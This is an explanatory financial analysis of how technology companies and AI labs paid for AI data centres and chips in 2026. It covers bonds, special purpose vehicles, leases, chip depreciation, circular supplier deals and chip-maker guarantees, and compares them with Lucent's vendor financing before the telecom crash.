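If the largest technology companies stopped raising outside money and left their reserves alone, they could spend $750 billion in 2027, only about 6% less than in 2026. From 2027 to 2030 they could spend about $3.4 trillion. If computing per dollar improves 1.49 times a year, their 2027 budget would buy about 1.4 times as much computing as their 2026 budget. The amount they could buy would then grow about 1.6 times a year, compared with recent growth of 2.5 times a year in the chips sold across the industry. A stall in AI revenue would therefore slow the build-out without ending it, provided their core businesses kept growing. That assumption is fairly generous, because a collapse in AI investment could hurt the wider economy and, with it, advertising.

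They might also be unable to cut back that quickly. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031. Meta has about $825 billion. Each total is more than six years of the company's operating cash flow at its recent rate. Such commitments keep construction going for a time after the reason for it has weakened, but they also use up cash that could pay for new research.

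A single lab needs much less than the whole build-out. At its third-quarter rate, Google Services earns about $157 billion a year in operating income. A research programme like Anthropic's costs about $20 billion a year, judging by the first half of 2026. If the profit grows by 10% a year and the research budget by 1.8 times, the profit could cover the budget for about four years. If the budget grows 2.5 times a year, it could do so for two and a half. If the budget instead starts at $50 billion, OpenAI's entire compute commitment for 2026, the profit could cover it for 2.3 years at the slower growth rate and 1.4 years at the faster one. These are upper limits, because Alphabet also has to pay tax and dividends, and it buys chips before their cost appears in a research budget. After that, Google DeepMind would need more revenue from AI or outside funding, just as an independent lab would.

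## How much can be borrowed against future AI revenue?

When their own cash ran short in 2026, the big technology companies turned mainly to lenders. AI companies had issued more than $500 billion of debt that year by early December, according to CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. The hyperscalers issued $279 billion of it, over 2.5 times what they had raised from bonds in all of 2025. Mint's *AI debt is hitting record levels at the worst possible time* reported a Wells Fargo estimate that bonds financed about a third of the year's AI capital spending, a larger share than in the telecom boom of the late 1990s.

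Someone who lends $100 at 7% gets at most $7 a year and the $100 back, however well AI turns out. Lenders therefore care less than shareholders do about the best outcome, and more about who will pay them if AI revenue is lower than expected.

### Ways to borrow

The simplest form of borrowing is a corporate bond, a loan from many investors to a whole company. In 2026, Amazon sold $63 billion of bonds in dollars and about $36 billion in other currencies, and Alphabet sold $45 billion in dollars and about $35 billion in other currencies, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). Because bondholders have a claim on the whole company, Alphabet can use profits from Google Search to repay bonds it sold to buy AI chips. Companies usually pay only interest on their bonds until they fall due. They then owe the full amount at once, and normally sell new bonds to pay off the old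 ones.

A company can also sign a long lease and let the landlord borrow. Data-centre leases have traditionally run for 10 to 15 years, according to Bisnow. The landlord's lenders count on the tenant's rent, and the tenant can't simply stop paying, so the lease is close to a debt.

Private loans come from banks or investment funds that negotiate directly with the borrower. They can suit an unusual project, but they are harder to resell, and outsiders see less of their terms.

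If a borrower doesn't repay a chip-backed loan, the lender can take the chips. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, expected its next such loan to cost 7% to 7.5% and cover over 90% of the spending it was meant to fund. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, which give holders no claim on particular chips, yielded about 17.5% in early December. Secured loans are cheaper partly because they leave less for everyone else if the company fails.

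A special purpose vehicle (SPV) can combine all of these by borrowing against its data centre or chips and repaying the loans from the rent a technology company pays it.

### Meta's Hyperion data centre

In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture to build and own the Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. The expected cost of about $27 billion covers the buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not the chips.

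1. **Ownership.** Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Each side pays its share of the cost, so about $21.6 billion comes from Blue Owl's side and $5.4 billion from Meta's.
2. **Starting cash.** Meta put in land and a partly built site. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta took out about $3 billion.
3. **Lenders.** Blue Owl's side borrowed part of its share by selling bonds privately to PIMCO, a large bond investor, and a few others.
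4. **Rent.** Meta leases the whole campus once it is finished. The leases last four years, and Meta can extend them.
5. **Guarantee.** If Meta leaves within the first 16 years of operation and certain conditions hold, it makes a payment that depends on what the campus is then worth. This is a residual value guarantee, and it has a cap.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta leaves when Blue Owl's side still owes its bondholders $18 billion, and that its share of the campus would sell for only $11 billion. If the guarantee brings it another $9 billion, the bondholders get all their money back and Blue Owl's investors keep $2 billion. If the cap limits the payment to $5 billion, Blue Owl's investors lose everything and the bondholders lose $2 billion. So Meta bears the first part of the loss, Blue Owl's investors the next and the bondholders the last. (Meta also loses on its own 20%.)

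The bondholders could lose money if Meta gets into financial trouble, or if it leaves and the capped payment is too small to cover their losses. They don't need Meta's AI models to earn anything, because Meta can pay the rent from its advertising revenue.

Meta gets a data centre without having to report all of the borrowing as its own. According to a Morgan Stanley analysis summarised in *AI“资本局* (董, 2026), Meta and Google both leave their data-centre SPVs out of their accounts during construction because they judge that they don't control the SPVs' most important activities. Morgan Stanley warned that the companies might have to change that judgement if they became more likely to have to cover a fall in an asset's value.

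Accounting choices can also change how an ordinary lease is reported. In mid-2026 Microsoft raised its estimate of its data centres' useful life from 15 years to 25. Accountants treat a lease that covers most of a building's life much like a purchase. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so many of Microsoft's leases moved into a category that it excludes from capex. Reported capex fell and free cash flow rose, although the rent stayed the same. Some of Microsoft's $18.6 billion of free cash flow in the third quarter may reflect this change.

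### How long do the chips last?

A building can earn rent for decades, but a chip has to pay for itself in a few years. If a company borrows $P$ at an interest rate $r$ and repays it in $n$ equal yearly instalments, each instalment is

$$\frac{P\,r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

The table applies this to a $10 billion loan for chips. The lowest rate is roughly the yield on Microsoft's long-term bonds in November 2026, and the highest is the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds.

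| Interest rate | Repaid over 3 years | Repaid over 5 years | Repaid over 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $3.7bn a year | $2.4bn a year | $2.0bn a year |
| 8% | $3.9bn a year | $2.5bn a year | $2.2bn a year |
| 17.5% | $4.6bn a year | $3.2bn a year | $2.8bn a year |

At 8% interest, cutting the repayment period from five years to three adds about $1.4 billion to annual payments. The interest rate on the five-year loan would have to rise to about 27% to add the same amount. If the chips stop earning revenue after three years, a company with the five-year loan still owes about $4.5 billion on them.

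Owners usually expect AI equipment to last four to six years, but a chip can lose much of its market value while it still works. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that this estimate was too long because Nvidia releases much better chips every two or three years, and that technology companies were overstating their profits by using it.

CoreWeave provides evidence both for and against older chips holding their value. CoreWeave (2026) reported that machines with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips produced 4.8 times as much output for one customer as the previous generation. To match the new machine's cost per unit of output, the older one would have to rent for about a fifth of the price. Yet rents for two even older generations, Hopper and Ampere, the latter first sold in 2020, rose by 30% to 50% in one quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises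 2026 forecast* (2026).

The rents are the better evidence for 2026 because customers are paying them for old chips, even though CoreWeave has an interest in reporting them. But they reflect a shortage, and if demand for AI fell, customers would give up the oldest chips first. The lender's collateral would then lose value just when the borrower was least able to make its payments. A chip's useful life therefore depends partly on the same future AI revenue that the loan was borrowed against.

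CoreWeave's profit is very sensitive to how long its equipment lasts. In the third quarter, its adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation (EBITDA) were $2.26 billion, but only $379 million after depreciation. If its equipment lasted a third less time than it assumes, depreciation would rise by half, or about $940 million, more than four times the $207 million of operating income it reported for the quarter.

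Lenders have become more cautious about the same risk. Brill, who manages corporate bonds at the investment firm Invesco, finds that they increasingly want faster repayment, finished buildings instead of construction sites, and stronger leases. Faster repayment protects lenders against short-lived chips, but it moves the borrower towards the left-hand column of the table, where costs are higher.

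### How much the companies already owe

The rating agency Moody's counted about $460 billion of direct debt in July 2026 across Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva (2026) republished. The six companies had also promised $1.2 trillion in lease payments. More than $820 billion of that was for leases that hadn't started because the data centres were still under construction.

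A lease appears on the tenant's balance sheet only when it begins. In February, Moody's found $662 billion of leases that hadn't yet begun at the five companies other than CoreWeave (Fortune, 2026), equal to 113% of their debt as Moody's adjusts it. Tenants have also been signing shorter leases, which leave more of their expected rent out of the accounts. Meta expected to stay at Hyperion for 16 years but signed for four, so its lease commits it to only four years of rent.

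Moody's and S&P initially disagreed about how much this mattered. Moody's warned early in 2026 that companies relying on such leases risked a "material" deterioration in their credit, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026).

In August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) listed SPVs and residual value guarantees among the arrangements that make the companies' credit harder to analyse. In October, Mark Habib, who leads S&P's work on digital infrastructure, told a roundtable that hyperscalers might carry more AI debt than the public can see. A hyperscaler may in effect guarantee a large development or support a smaller AI company without disclosing the obligation. Habib had no estimate of the amount and saw no need to change ratings yet, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive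 Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026).

Some larger published totals include commitments other than debt. Morgan Stanley counted $3.1 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at the hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom. About $1.7 trillion of that is purchase commitments, including $707 billion at Google. Such a total can count the same equipment twice if a cloud company has promised to buy chips from Nvidia and Nvidia has promised to buy the parts. The rating agency KBRA counted $3.2 trillion for seven companies, up from $575 billion at the end of 2024. The increase is more informative than the total because it shows how much future cash the companies have already committed.

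Their earnings have grown too. Since the end of 2024, hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion and their yearly EBITDA by $323 billion, according to Brill, whose firm may hold their bonds. The extra debt is therefore little more than a year of the extra earnings. EBITDA overstates how much a company can repay if it has to replace its chips every few years, because it leaves out depreciation. Still, KBRA found that six of its seven companies had debt and leases below 1.5 times earnings, which is low.

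### What lenders charged in autumn 2026

A bond's credit spread is the extra yield that investors demand for lending to a company instead of the US government. In early November, the average spread for companies with good credit ratings was about 0.95 percentage points, up from 0.74 a year earlier, according to Mint. The government yields to which this spread is added had also risen, with ten-year US Treasuries yielding 5.07% on December 2.

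AI borrowers fared very differently. Most of the spread changes below come from a Reuters analysis, carried by CNA, of 110 bonds due between 2029 and 2033. The yields on Microsoft's and Oracle's longest bonds come from *Oracle Anleihen* (2026), a German market report.

| Borrower | Median rise in spread over three months to December 2 | Example of a yield |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 points | about 6.1% (Microsoft, long-dated, November 2) |
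| Data-centre projects | 1.18 points | 13% (Galaxy Helios, November 5) |
| Oracle | 1.78 points | about 8.4% (due 2066, November 2) |
| CoreWeave, unsecured | 5.57 points | about 17.5% (early December) |

Two data-centre bonds suggest that borrowing costs depend heavily on the tenant. The spread rose by 0.61 points on bonds from Black Pearl Compute, which leases a data centre to Amazon, and by 2.90 points on bonds from Galaxy, which leases its Helios campus to CoreWeave. Galaxy had borrowed at 9.875% in July, but by early November investors wanted 13%, according to The Standard's *AI debt faces pressure as Democrats prepare to take over Congress* (2026).

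Even the strongest companies have found lenders less eager. Investors offered to buy nearly five dollars of hyperscaler bonds for each dollar on sale in February, but less than two dollars in July, according to figures from Apollo's chief economist in Fortune (2026). Amazon had to pay about 0.2 percentage points extra on its longest bonds that month. At the end of October, S&P put Meta's AA- rating on a negative outlook because Meta has fewer ways than its rivals to make money from AI. These penalties are small. An extra 0.2 percentage points on $25 billion of debt costs $50 million a year, which Amazon earns from its ordinary business within hours.

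### Oracle depends on OpenAI

Oracle has much less other income to fall back on. It owed $125.3 billion at the end of August, nearly twice its yearly revenue of $67.4 billion, according to Reuters' *Oracle raises $20 billion through stock and bond sales*. In July, S&P cut its credit rating to BBB-, one step above "junk" debt, which many institutions can hold only in limited amounts. Moody's and Fitch rate it one step higher than S&P does.

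In June, Oracle said it would take on no more debt in 2026, but in November it sold $10 billion of bonds, at interest rates from 7% to 8.65%, and $10 billion of shares. Protos' *Nvidia’s bad news is even worse for Oracle* reports that Oracle's notes due in 2029 yielded 4.6% when it sold them in February. Notes due in the same year yielded 7% in November. Of that 2.4-point rise, 1.45 points came from investors demanding a larger premium to lend to Oracle, and the rest came from higher government yields. Oracle could still borrow at these rates. The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity* reports that orders for the $10 billion of bonds peaked at $38 billion.

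*Oracle Anleihe* (2026) reports that by the end of November, insuring Oracle's debt against default for five years cost a record 3.71% of the amount insured per year. The price was about 2% in the 2008 financial crisis. Under the common assumption that lenders recover 40% of what they are owed after a default, the November price implies roughly a one-in-four chance of default within five years. The true odds are probably lower, since sellers of this insurance also charge for bearing risk.

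Much of the worry concerns one customer, OpenAI. Oracle has $664 billion of contracted future revenue, and Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*, estimates that about 45% of it depends on OpenAI. That share is close to the value of the two companies' main contract, reportedly $300 billion over five years starting in 2027 (ServerNews, *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*). The contract averages $60 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI's whole compute commitment for 2026 (about $50 billion) and its 2025 revenue ($13 billion).

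Dubitsky, a longstanding critic of Oracle, argues that OpenAI is in effect renting Oracle's credit rating. Lenders who would hesitate to give OpenAI tens of billions of dollars lend to Oracle instead, and Oracle builds for OpenAI. This description seems right, but he also claims that Oracle deserves a rating six steps lower, which is much lower than any of the three agencies thinks.

Oracle responded in November that it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfil the OpenAI contract, including financing from its suppliers. That funding would let Oracle finish the data centres, but OpenAI might still be unable to pay the rent, and Oracle will owe its own lenders and landlords either way. Oracle has tried to limit this risk in newer contracts, most of which require customers to pay in advance or bring their own hardware. Advance payments are also a form of borrowing, and Oracle has to record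 interest on them. It received $4.6 billion in advance payments in one recent quarter.

CoreWeave is weaker still, with about $47 billion of debt and a third-quarter interest bill of $846 million, four times its operating income. But it also expects $132.5 billion of revenue from signed contracts, so lenders will still lend to it at around 7% against its chips and contracts. CoreWeave has ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields. It expects customers' advance payments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to fund most of its 2027 spending.

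### Borrowing faster than repayments fall due

Debt can pay for a data centre years before customers do, but if a company borrows the same amount each year, its repayments soon exceed its new loans. Suppose it borrows $10 billion at the start of every year at 8% and repays each loan over five years. It repays $2.5 billion in the first year, $5 billion in the second, $7.5 billion in the third and $10 billion in the fourth, when repayments equal new borrowing. Over those four years it borrows $40 billion but has only about $15 billion more to spend than if it hadn't borrowed. From the fifth year on, it repays more than it borrows. With three-year loans, this happens from the third year. To keep borrowing more than it repays without more revenue, the company needs lenders who will lend it more every year.

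How long lenders would keep lending depends on whose income backs the debt. Alphabet and Meta would repay their bonds mostly from advertising income, so they could keep borrowing through several years of slow AI adoption. In the earlier case, AI and cloud income stalls and the five largest companies' other businesses bring in about $500 billion a year. If lenders let the five owe twice that annual income, they could borrow about $540 billion on top of the $460 billion that Moody's counted. That would cover their shortfall until about mid-2028 if capex grew by 30% a year, or until late 2027 if it grew by 70%. If lenders let them owe three times that income, the money would last until early 2029 with 30% growth or spring 2028 with 70%.

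These limits are guesses, and the sum ignores interest. Including leases could change the answer more than better limits or adding interest would. Adding the $1.2 trillion of lease commitments to the direct debt gives about $1.66 trillion, more than three times $500 billion. The rent is due over many years, so it burdens the borrower less than a bond of the same size, but lenders who count it in full would lend little more.

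Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to sell $420 billion of bonds in 2027, 60% more than in 2026, according to *Tech-Anleihen* (2026). That would cover the $290 billion gap in the slower case, but not the $610 billion gap in the faster one.

Debt that depends on a lab's promise to pay leaves less time for AI revenue to arrive. Oracle's lenders need OpenAI to find $60 billion a year from customers or its own investors, beginning in 2027. AI bond prices have fallen since October because investors doubted that returns would arrive soon enough, so lenders are already charging more for the risk of slow revenue. The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026) reports S&P's view that AI adoption and income must grow to justify the spending plans.

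The chips would still be available after a default. If CoreWeave failed, its secured lenders would take over its equipment and want to rent it out, perhaps at a lower price. Labs could keep training models on that equipment even though the lenders would never fully recover their money, but labs would struggle to get the next, larger data centre financed on the same terms.

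## Do deals between chip makers, cloud companies and AI labs bring in new money?

Lenders are more likely to trust an AI lab's promise to pay when a richer company guarantees it. In 2026 the guarantor was often one of the lab's suppliers. Nvidia, Broadcom, Google and others invested in labs, offered them loans or guaranteed their debts. Some of the money in these circular deals returns to the supplier as sales, so the headline amount can overstate how much new money has reached AI.

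### Following $10 billion around the circle

Suppose a chip maker keeps 75 cents of each dollar of sales after manufacturing costs, which is close to Nvidia's margin. It invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on the chip maker's products. To make those products, the chip maker has to pay $2.5 billion to outside companies, such as chip factories and memory suppliers.

| | Cash in | Cash out | Net cash | What it gains |
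|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | $10bn | $12.5bn | −$2.5bn | $10bn of shares in the lab |
| Lab | $10bn | $10bn | none | $10bn of chips |
| Manufacturers | $2.5bn | none | +$2.5bn | payment for their work |

The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit, yet it has less cash than before. In effect, it has taken its profit in shares. The lab has chips it couldn't otherwise afford, so for the lab the $10 billion is outside capital like any other. But the two companies together have paid out only $2.5 billion, the cost of making the chips.

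If buildings and cooling for the chips cost another $5 billion and the first year's power and staff cost $1.5 billion, the project has to pay outsiders $9 billion in all. The deal has supplied $2.5 billion of that, and the remaining $6.5 billion has to come from customers, lenders or other shareholders.

How much the chip maker gives up for the shares depends on the market. During a shortage, another customer would have paid $10 billion in cash for the same chips, so the shares cost $10 billion. In a glut, the chips might have stayed unsold, and the shares cost only $2.5 billion. The recent deals look more like the shortage case. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia Has Become a Banker to the AI Boom*, from August 2026, expected the supply of AI chips to lag demand for at least another year or two.

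### OpenAI's suppliers

In September 2025 Nvidia signed a nonbinding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in steps, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a Nvidia investment of $30 billion, 70% below the letter's maximum. If OpenAI spent all $30 billion on Nvidia chips, about $7.5 billion would reach outsiders, assuming the same margin as in the example.

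In October 2025, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, agreed to give OpenAI warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares. In return, OpenAI plans to install 6 gigawatts of AMD chips. Warrants are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, in this case one cent each. OpenAI can use them in stages as it installs the chips and AMD's share price passes set levels, the last of which is $600. At that price, the full 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

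OpenAI could sell the AMD shares on the stock market and pay for chips with the proceeds. That would be new money because it would come from investors, although AMD's existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company. But if enthusiasm for AI faded and AMD's shares fell, OpenAI would lose this source of funding just when other money was also getting scarce.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by October 2025, when the two companies reorganised their partnership. The reorganisation left Microsoft with a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Even if all of Microsoft's $13 billion went towards that contract, it would cover only about 5% of the total. OpenAI has to get the rest from customers and other investors, on top of what it owes Oracle.

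### What Anthropic has promised and what it has paid

Anthropic's prospectus shows more clearly who owes what. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* gives the end dates below, TradingPedia's *Broadcom Lines Up $42B in Chip Financing for Anthropic* (2026) covers the Broadcom lease, and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* and The Indian Express give the exit terms.

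| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | Can it get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $114.5bn by July 2033 | no, it pays the difference if it uses less |
| Amazon | at least $110bn by April 2036 | no, on similar terms |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn by May 2033 | only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| Broadcom | $125.2bn over five years, for leased chips | only after a default |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | yes, with 90 days' notice after early 2027 |

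Announced totals mix firm commitments with ones that can be cancelled. In September, CNA reported on a draft document showing that Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion with six partners, with about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The other 20% roughly equals the sum of two deals in the draft: up to $84.5 billion for computing from Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) and over $20 billion for capacity from AMD. The SpaceX deal has since grown, but Anthropic can still leave it within months.

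Anthropic's $895 billion of purchase and lease obligations covers many more suppliers. The half due by the end of 2030 averages about $105 billion a year, well above the company's October run rate, so it can't meet them without growing. Even binding contracts may change, though. Corey Quinn, an economist who advises companies on cloud spending, told CNBC that Anthropic and Amazon would almost certainly renegotiate their ten-year agreement long before it ended, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO*.

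Much less cash has changed hands. From January 2025 to September 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs came to about $26 billion across all suppliers. By late October, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Together, that is about $41 billion, more than Anthropic's computing costs over the period, even after adding all of its 2024 costs of about $3.4 billion. Most of Anthropic's payments back to these two suppliers are still to come.

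Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion more and Google $20 billion more, both with conditions. Together with what the two companies have already paid, that makes $76 billion, about a third of the $224.5 billion minimum that Anthropic has to pay them. Even if Anthropic used all of this money for those payments, about two thirds of the minimum would have to come from its customers or from investors who don't sell it cloud computing.

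The promised money is easy to count twice. Anthropic can draw up to $77 billion of convertible notes from Amazon, Google and Broadcom. This is almost certainly the same money as Amazon's $15 billion, Google's $20 billion and Broadcom's $42 billion facility, since those amounts add up to $77 billion.

The November share sale had a similar overlap, because seven suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of stock alongside it. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* lists $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, $2.5 billion from AMD, $1 billion each from Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft, and $500 million from TSMC. But the filing quoted in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round* counts Google's purchase towards what it had already promised. TSMC manufactures chips for Nvidia and Broadcom, and Micron makes memory, so even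 the outsiders who receive the $2.5 billion in the example have begun to invest in labs.

Suppliers were still the smaller source of money in November. At least two thirds came from other investors, whether or not the $81.3 billion total includes the suppliers' $26 billion.

Amazon has made a very large paper gain by investing early in Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors calculated from the final prospectus that Amazon's convertible notes gave it a claim on 1.84 billion shares, worth about $152.8 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. The gain is hard to measure before anyone sells. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon's and Anthropic's earlier valuations of the notes differed by $15.7 billion. Amazon also can't use the gain to pay for a data centre until it sells the shares or borrows against them.

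### Leasing chips with the maker's guarantee

From June 2026, Broadcom financed sales to Anthropic without providing the money itself. Seligson and Barbuscia, in *Bond traders agonise over $70 bn of shadow credit backstops*, describe an arrangement similar to Meta's Hyperion deal, except that the special purpose vehicle buys chips for a lab and the chip maker guarantees their residual value. If the lab stops paying, the vehicle must rent out or sell the chips before the chip maker covers any shortfall. Unlike Meta, which can decide whether to leave its own building, Broadcom can't control whether Anthropic is able to pay.

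In the earlier example, lenders would now put up the $10 billion. The chip maker would receive cash for its chips, pay the manufacturers $2.5 billion and keep $7.5 billion. The lab would still get $10 billion of chips, but all of the money would be new. In exchange, the chip maker would take on the risk of having to pay later.

| Deal | Size | Chip maker's guarantee | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, Big Sky (for Anthropic) | $35bn | up to $29bn | agreed in June 2026 |
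| Broadcom, second vehicle (for Anthropic) | $63bn | up to $43bn | announced in October 2026, deliveries from 2027 |
| Nvidia, Ohio campus (for OpenAI) | 4.25 gigawatts at first | up to $105bn | signed in August 2026 |
| Nvidia, Wall Street platforms | over $500bn | up to 25% of a project | non-final agreements |

Only the two Broadcom deals bring in large sums of lenders' money for chips. Nvidia announced the $500 billion in August with six investment firms, including Apollo and Blackstone. But *THE CONTINUITY STACK* (Perera, 2026) points out that it consisted of memorandums still subject to final agreements, and nobody had committed the cash. The largest estimates of Nvidia's exposure under these platforms, $125 billion, come from taking a quarter of the $500 billion.

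Chip loans typically last about five years, so the chip maker's risk as guarantor falls quickly. Suppose a vehicle like Big Sky repays its $35 billion in five equal yearly steps and the lab stops paying after two years. The vehicle then owes $21 billion. If the chips sell for 40% of their original price, or $14 billion, the chip maker pays the remaining $7 billion. If they sell for 20%, it pays $14 billion. After four years the vehicle owes only $7 billion, which even a sale at 20% would cover. The chip maker is therefore most exposed if the lab fails early and the chips lose value fast.

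Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, described the $63 billion deal as proof that capital was available to finance growing demand for AI compute, according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Partners With Wall Street Bigwigs To Forge $63B Deal*. The deal partly supports his claim. The senior loans, which are repaid first, total about $43.5 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Broadcom guarantees up to $43 billion, so the senior lenders are relying heavily on Broadcom. The remaining $19.5 billion or so is junior debt from Blackstone. Investors' willingness to hold that debt is better evidence that they trust Anthropic and the chips.

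Broadcom may also lend to Anthropic directly. Its $42 billion facility could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion chip lease, and the notes could convert into Anthropic shares. TradingPedia reported that Broadcom can bring in a partner to provide the money. If Broadcom provides it instead, the deal will be much closer to the first example, because Broadcom will be financing the payments for its own chips.

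Nvidia's Ohio guarantee is different because it covers buildings. SB Energy, a developer, will own the campus, and OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease. If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must first try to find a tenant at the same rent and then try to sell the campus. Nvidia pays only any remaining shortfall (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

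Nvidia gets the exclusive right to supply chips for the first half of the site, and it has paid $1.5 billion in advance for shares in SB Energy. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) reports that Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by November 17. Each Ohio guarantee begins only when its building is finished, and Nvidia expects the first to begin after January 2028, so the absence of losses so far is almost no evidence about the risk.

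Nvidia and Google have also made smaller promises. Nvidia has agreed to be the customer of last resort for two Australian cloud companies and, in a deal worth $6.3 billion, to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. Google has guaranteed $19 billion of Anthropic's lease commitments to Terawulf, a data-centre company, and would pay the remaining rent or a termination fee if Anthropic became insolvent.

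A guarantee may also reduce the revenue a chip maker reports. Morgan Stanley's analysts, whose work 董 summarises, think the chip maker may have to treat part of the sale price as payment for the guarantee. If a guarantee on $10 billion of chips is worth $500 million, the chip maker would report $9.5 billion in revenue and record the rest as a liability. Its sales figures would then be less inflated, provided it values the guarantee honestly.

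### Lucent and the telecom crash

Equipment makers have financed their customers before. Lucent, which AT&T spun off in the mid-1990s, made equipment for telephone and internet networks. A 1996 law opened more of the American telephone market to competition, and new operators appeared with ambitious plans and very little money. Lucent lent them money to buy its equipment and guaranteed loans they took from other lenders. By 2000 it had promised customers around $8 billion in loans and guarantees, equal to roughly a quarter of its yearly revenue.

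The loans produced sales that looked like evidence of demand for more networks, which helped operators raise money and order more equipment. But they built far more capacity than people would pay to use, and when investors stopped funding them in 2000 and 2001, many went bankrupt. In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which provided wireless connections to offices and went bankrupt in April 2001. Lucent lost money on its loans as its orders collapsed, and equipment from failed operators came onto the second-hand market.

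Lisa Heffernan, who wrote a book about Lucent's decline, said of its lending that "vendor financing opened doors that were shut for a reason," according to Hindustan Times. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also alleged in 2004 that part of Lucent's reported growth was improper, because the company had counted shipments to distributors as revenue while secretly promising to buy back equipment they couldn't sell. Lucent settled the case. By the time it merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, its workforce had shrunk to about a third of its original size.

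The sums are far larger than in Lucent's case. Broadcom's two guarantees and its loan facility total up to $114 billion, about equal to the $115 billion in AI chip revenue it projects for its 2027 fiscal year. Lucent's promises equaled about three months of its sales. This comparison overstates Broadcom's exposure, because it leaves out the company's other revenue, the $114 billion is a maximum, and the guarantees shrink as the vehicles repay their debts. Even so, the chip makers' exposure is not small by Lucent's standards.

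The companies giving the guarantees are much stronger than Lucent was. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia had more than $80 billion of cash and marketable securities, and possible guarantees of about $230 billion. If half of the guaranteed deals failed and each cost it 40% of the maximum, Nvidia would lose $46 billion, which it could cover with its cash and securities. It also held $72.5 billion of stakes in other companies, but those would be a poor reserve because many are in the cloud companies and labs that would be failing.

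Customer demand is the largest difference. Lucent's borrowers spent money on networks that few people used. From January 2025 to September 2026, Anthropic's customers paid it about $37.8 billion, while its compute bill was $26 billion. It could have bought that computing without any supplier's money, although it would have struggled to cover staff and other costs as well. OpenAI looks more like a telecom start-up, since its costs in 2025 were more than twice its revenue, but it has far more customers than Winstar had.

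### Real customers, shared losses

The best defence of circular deals is that chip makers have more profit than they can usefully spend on making chips, while labs have customers but not enough cash. John Lloyd, who manages credit investments at Janus Henderson, told Seligson and Barbuscia that growth in AI use would have to collapse before lenders called on the guarantees. Anthropic's figures support him for now, but they are much weaker evidence that demand will grow enough to fill the contracts lasting until 2036, which suppliers report as future orders.

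Outsiders also have trouble checking how much of that demand is independent. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, but both sides named only four of them. Anthropic's commitment of about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, for instance, appears by name in Akamai's filings but nowhere in Anthropic's. An analyst who adds up suppliers' orders may therefore mistake one lab for several customers.

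A more serious criticism is that the deals tie many companies to the same few sources of income. Google is expected to own about 13% of Anthropic, sells it computing, and has guaranteed some of its rent. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose on all three. Broadcom would face claims on its guarantees while losing the company it expects to be its largest compute customer in 2027. The chips the vehicles then sold would compete with Broadcom's new ones.

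Analysts at CreditSights compare Nvidia's guarantees to selling a put, an option that lets its holder sell something at an agreed price even if the market price has collapsed. The seller pays out almost entirely in bad years, when the sums are large. In a slump, a chip maker would have to pay out on its guarantees on top of losing sales, leaving it less to invest in the next lab. Moody's has little concern about Broadcom's first guarantee but worries about many such deals in a short period. Bank of America's strategists think Broadcom's platform could reach $370 billion of senior debt by mid-2029.

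The same ties give suppliers a reason to help a struggling lab survive. A supplier with no stake in Anthropic might demand full payment, but Google or Amazon could accept less, or take shares instead of cash, to protect a much larger investment. Such concessions could help a lab survive a bad year, but they would not fund a larger training budget the year after.

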